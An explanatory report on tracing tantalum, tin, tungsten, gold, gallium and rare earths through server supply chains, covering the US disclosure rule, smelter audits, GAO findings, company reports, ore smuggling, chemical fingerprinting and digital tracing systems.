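The longest-running efforts to trace minerals cover tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. A server can contain all four, for example in capacitors, solder, chip wiring and connector plating. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have profited from mining them, so the U.S. Congress passed a law in 2010 that requires listed companies to report on their use of these minerals. The SEC adopted the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

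A company that needs any of these metals for its products has to:

1. make a reasonable inquiry into whether they came from Congo or one of its nine neighbours;
2. investigate their source and chain of custody if they may have come from there and may not be scrap;
3. publish a report on that investigation.

The rule requires disclosure but does not forbid any purchases. Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company must report a discovery that its purchases supported conflict, but faces no sanction for it. The rule remains in force despite its cost and political pressure to end it. According to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), companies still had to inquire into origin in good faith this year, although the SEC continued its enforcement relief for parts of the investigation.

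Most companies survey their suppliers with the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, a standard form from the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body. For example, a capacitor maker lists the smelters that process its tantalum and sends the form to the board maker, which combines it with forms from other suppliers and passes the result to the server company. Dell's *Public disclosure of due diligence processes for 3TG and cobalt in products* describes the same tools, so a buyer of Dell servers also relies on this chain of forms.

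The RMI also runs an audit programme for smelters, and it accepts gold audits by two other bodies. Independent auditors examine how a smelter buys its ore and how it checks where the ore came from. This approach suits a facility that mixes all its ore, because one audit covers many customers and the buyer doesn't have to work out which ore went into its batch. But the auditor judges the smelter's checks, and a smelter that follows good procedures can still accept a bag of ore with false papers.

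### Nearly every supplier answers, but the origin stays unknown

For GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), its final mandated review, the agency sampled 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. It estimates that 94% of filers went on to a full investigation. Of those:

- 62% could not determine whether their minerals came from the Congo region;
- 33% concluded that the minerals may have come from there;
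- 5% gave no clear answer.

None ruled the region out. About 58% of all filers therefore investigated and still could not tell whether their minerals came from any of ten countries, which is much easier than identifying a mine. Only 15% of those that investigated could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of these filers said the minerals had not.

The share that could not determine origin fell from 67% for filings in 2015 (GAO, 2016) to 44% in 2020 (GAO, *Conflict Minerals*, 2021), then rose to 53% in 2022 (GAO, *Conflict Minerals* review of that year's filings). These are sample estimates, and the increase from 53% to 62% could be chance, but eight years of forms and audits have not brought steady improvement.

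Refusals are the main obstacle to tracing foundries and other sub-tier suppliers, but not to tracing metals and minerals. Intel got completed forms from 98% of the 55 suppliers it surveyed. NVIDIA's *Conflict Minerals Report* (2025) reports replies from all 130 suppliers the company asked. A supplier risks little by naming a smelter, because the customer cannot bypass the supplier and buy capacitors from the smelter.

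| | Intel, for 2025 | AMD, for 2025 | NVIDIA, for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelters and refiners that suppliers listed | 215 | 219 | 246 |
| Of these, linked to ore from the Congo region | At least 31 | 16 | 39 |

The second row counts facilities, not amounts of metal. AMD also counts smelters "known" to use the region's ore, while Intel includes those it has reason to believe may use it. So the figures don't show that AMD's metal is less likely to be Congolese.

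NVIDIA's list includes 211 facilities that had passed an audit. Another 27 had closed, had temporarily stopped work or turned out not to be smelters, which suggests that some suppliers send old lists. NVIDIA concludes that it cannot determine the origin of all the metal in its products. AMD lists 89 countries and territories as possible origins but cannot name specific countries with certainty, because the RMI's data groups countries together.

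The lists also reveal little about any one product. AMD names 33 tantalum processors and NVIDIA names 36, and 32 of them are the same. AMD acknowledges that some suppliers fill in the form for their whole company, so a list can include smelters that never supplied the parts AMD bought. Combining the forms also makes the list less specific. If ten suppliers each named ten of 33 smelters at random, the merged list would contain about 32 of the 33. A large chip company's list is therefore close to a directory of the world's tantalum industry. An operator who wants to know about one capacitor should ask its maker for a form that covers only that product.

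### How Intel traced its tantalum

Intel showed what a large buyer could do with more effort. In about 2009, before the rule existed, it began asking its suppliers which smelters they used. Its staff then visited dozens of smelters, and the company helped set up the industry's audit programme so that each customer would not have to inspect every smelter. Intel aimed to show by the end of 2012 that the tantalum in its microprocessors did not finance armed groups in the Congo region, and reported that it had succeeded. In January 2014 it announced that it was making microprocessors that met this standard for all four metals.

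Tantalum took about three years, and the other three metals took about one more. Intel had advantages that most server makers lack. It made most of its processors in its own factories and bought many of the materials directly, so fewer companies stood between it and the smelters.

Intel's claim did not require it to match a processor to a mine. Its tantalum could come from Congo, Australia or Brazil, provided that the smelter's checks showed no link to armed groups. The claim covered Intel's microprocessors but not the servers that other companies built around them. A processor contains a little tantalum in the thin layers that line its copper wiring. The capacitors on the circuit board, which other companies make and choose, can contain much more.

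In its latest report, Intel covers more products but claims less than before, offering "reasonable, not absolute, assurance" and warning that its sources may be incomplete or fraudulent.

### Smuggled ore with genuine tags

Smelters depend in turn on information from mines and traders. In Congo and Rwanda, the main tracing scheme for tin, tantalum and tungsten is ITSCI, which the tin industry set up. Workers attach numbered tags to bags of ore, record their weight and keep them apart from untagged ore, which is a form of segregation. Government officials help inspect the mines and oversee the tagging.

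Officials in the region grade mines by colour. A green mine has passed inspection and can export certified ore, while a red one has serious violations and can't export for at least six months. Green mines need a new inspection every year, so an armed group that moved in soon after one inspection could go unnoticed until the next.

The tags can also end up on the wrong ore. The campaign group Global Witness reported in April 2022 that the scheme had allowed ore from uninspected mines, some controlled by armed groups, to receive tags from approved mines. ITSCI rejected the allegations. GAO also cites United Nations investigators, who found evidence that smugglers used tracing documents to pass off illicit ore. In December 2023 the investigators reported that checks on the three metals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu. In June 2024 they reported that armed groups, including the rebel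 group M23, still controlled the trade there. Some of the ore went to Rwanda, whose recorded tantalum exports rose 50% in 2023.

If a tag is false from the start, later checks repeat the error, as they would with a false first entry in a shared ledger. The auditor sees only that the smelter checked the tag's number, and the server company then reports the smelter as approved. Only someone who compares the tag with the ore or the mine is likely to discover the problem.

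Congo's government made this argument in criminal complaints it filed against Apple subsidiaries in France and Belgium in December 2024. Its lawyers accused them of using minerals that smugglers had taken from Congo and laundered through international supply chains. Apple strongly disputed the claims and said it had already told its suppliers to stop buying the four metals from Congo and Rwanda because the fighting made audits too difficult. In January 2025, Congo's lawyers said a Belgian investigating judge had taken up the case. French prosecutors dropped the complaint there the next month. Neither step established where the tantalum in an Apple device had come from.

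Withdrawing from the region makes a buyer's claim easier to defend, but it harms miners who have nothing to do with armed groups. Intel says it does not want to eliminate Congolese minerals, and AMD warns that dropping a smelter can harm local communities. Merket and colleagues describe the same problem in cobalt, where the materials company Umicore excludes ore from small-scale Congolese miners. Buyers who withdraw may still receive Congolese ore, since ore that has crossed a border with false papers appears to come from elsewhere.

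Gold is the hardest of the four to trace because a valuable amount fits in a pocket. Most gold from Congo's small mines leaves the country illegally, according to UN investigators whom GAO cites, and much of it goes to Dubai. In Ituri province, taxes, fees and transport add 18 to 22% to the cost of exporting this gold legally, which makes it more expensive than gold on the world market. Legal exporters would lose money, so better tags alone are unlikely to stop the smuggling.

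GAO found no evidence that the disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and it linked the rule to a spread of violence around informal gold mines. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods. Experts told GAO that the rule had pushed companies to track their minerals more closely. Better tracking helps a buyer avoid a bad source, but another buyer may still buy the ore.

### Chemical fingerprints

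Merket and colleagues sort evidence of origin into three levels. The weakest is a statement of intent, such as a supplier's sourcing policy. The middle level is transaction records, including tags, weights and blockchain entries. The strongest is a scientific test of whether the material fits its claimed origin.

Germany's geological survey, BGR, developed a test to check the origin of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore from Central Africa. The laboratory measures the minerals and trace elements in a sample and compares them with reference samples from known mines. Deposits differ in composition because they formed at different times and under different conditions, so the test may show that a bag tagged as coming from one mine contains grains that do not match that mine's ore.

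Testing separate grains can also reveal mixing. If a tenth of the grains in a bag came from another deposit and the laboratory can recognise them, testing 30 random grains gives a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding at least one. The chance is much lower if the two deposits are hard to tell apart, as they may be when neighbouring mines work the same body of ore. The test also needs up-to-date reference samples, and collecting them can be dangerous where armed groups control the mines.

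A mismatch between an ore's fingerprint and its tag is strong evidence against the tag, but a match only shows that the tag could be true. Merket and colleagues recommend fingerprinting as an occasional check on continuous records, and note that its cost and maturity vary widely between minerals. The best time to use it is before smelting, because the furnace destroys the grains. A server maker cannot run this test on a finished capacitor, but it can ask whether the smelter has incoming ore tested and what happens when a sample fails.

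### Twenty-seven digital tracing systems

Many companies now sell software that they say can trace materials from the mine to the finished product. Merket and colleagues compared 27 digital tracing systems, using published information and more than 20 interviews. The systems were 17 commercial products, four research projects, three sets of shared technical infrastructure and three programmes that bring together companies, governments and other groups.

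The commercial products work best at refineries and factories, which already keep digital records. They can spread quickly from one customer to another, but their vendors often lack the local knowledge and authority to deal with a dangerous mining area. Programmes such as ITSCI reach the mine, but they need many people on the ground, so they cost more per tonne and grow slowly.

Data from the mines tends to lose its detail at the refinery. Merket and colleagues consider one uniform system from mine to product "rarely realistic" and recommend linking separate systems through common identifiers and data formats. Commercial secrecy and politics can both hinder this. Tension between Congo and Rwanda has already complicated the exchange of tracing data in the region.

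The study also found that buyers get most of the benefit from tracing while miners and traders bear too much of the cost. Small-scale miners may have no electricity, internet connection or written records, so a system that requires all three would exclude them. Merket and colleagues suggest starting the record where traders first pool the ore. This is practical, but the record then cannot show which pit the ore came from.

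Merket and colleagues chose the systems for variety and did not rank them or test whether their records were true. Their comparison is good evidence of what the systems are designed to do, but it includes no error rates. A buyer should ask which custody model a system uses, who enters the first record and whether anyone tests the ore.

### Gallium and rare earths

Gallium and rare earths have no comparable network of audited refiners, even though governments now worry about their supply at least as much. NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* describes supplier surveys on cobalt, mica, graphite, lithium, nickel and copper as well as the original four metals. A server maker can still ask suppliers about gallium using the RMI's third form, the Additional Minerals Reporting Template, which NEC (2026) describes as covering minerals the other two forms leave out. It would get the name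 of a refinery but have no established list of audited refineries to check it against.

Gallium is difficult to trace to a mine even in principle. It is a by-product of aluminium, and one plant may process bauxite from several mines in the same tanks, so the sources are mixed before anyone has any gallium to sell. A server maker can realistically find out:

- which power converters contain gallium nitride transistors, and who makes them;
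- who supplied the gallium nitride wafers, if the transistor maker will say;
- which refinery sold the gallium, if the wafer maker kept batch records.

For most transistors that contain gallium, the metal probably came from China, so a claim that it came from somewhere else needs checking. One way to check is to compare quantities. If a refinery outside China produces 10 tonnes a year and its customers say they bought 25 tonnes from it that year, at least 15 tonnes must have come from older stock or another source. A single server maker cannot see all those purchases, so an auditor or an industry body would have to add them up.

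A server maker can trace the rare earths in a cooling fan by asking the fan maker who made the magnet, then asking the magnet maker who supplied the alloy and who separated the rare earths. Suppliers' answers to similar questions revealed the Chinese alloy in the F-35's magnets. Separation plants may combine material from several mines, so they are the natural place for audits like those of tantalum smelters.

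ISO 23664 is an international standard for designing rare-earth tracing systems, and an EU-funded project called MaDiTraCe is building a prototype certification scheme for critical minerals. Neither yet provides a long list of refiners that independent auditors have visited, which server makers already have for tantalum. Until such a list exists for rare earths, a server maker that has to account for its magnets under China's suspended export rule or the American order on defence supply chains will depend on purchase records from each company between the fan and the separation plant. If one of those companies bought from a trader who kept no records, the accurate entry for everything upstream of that trader is "unknown".
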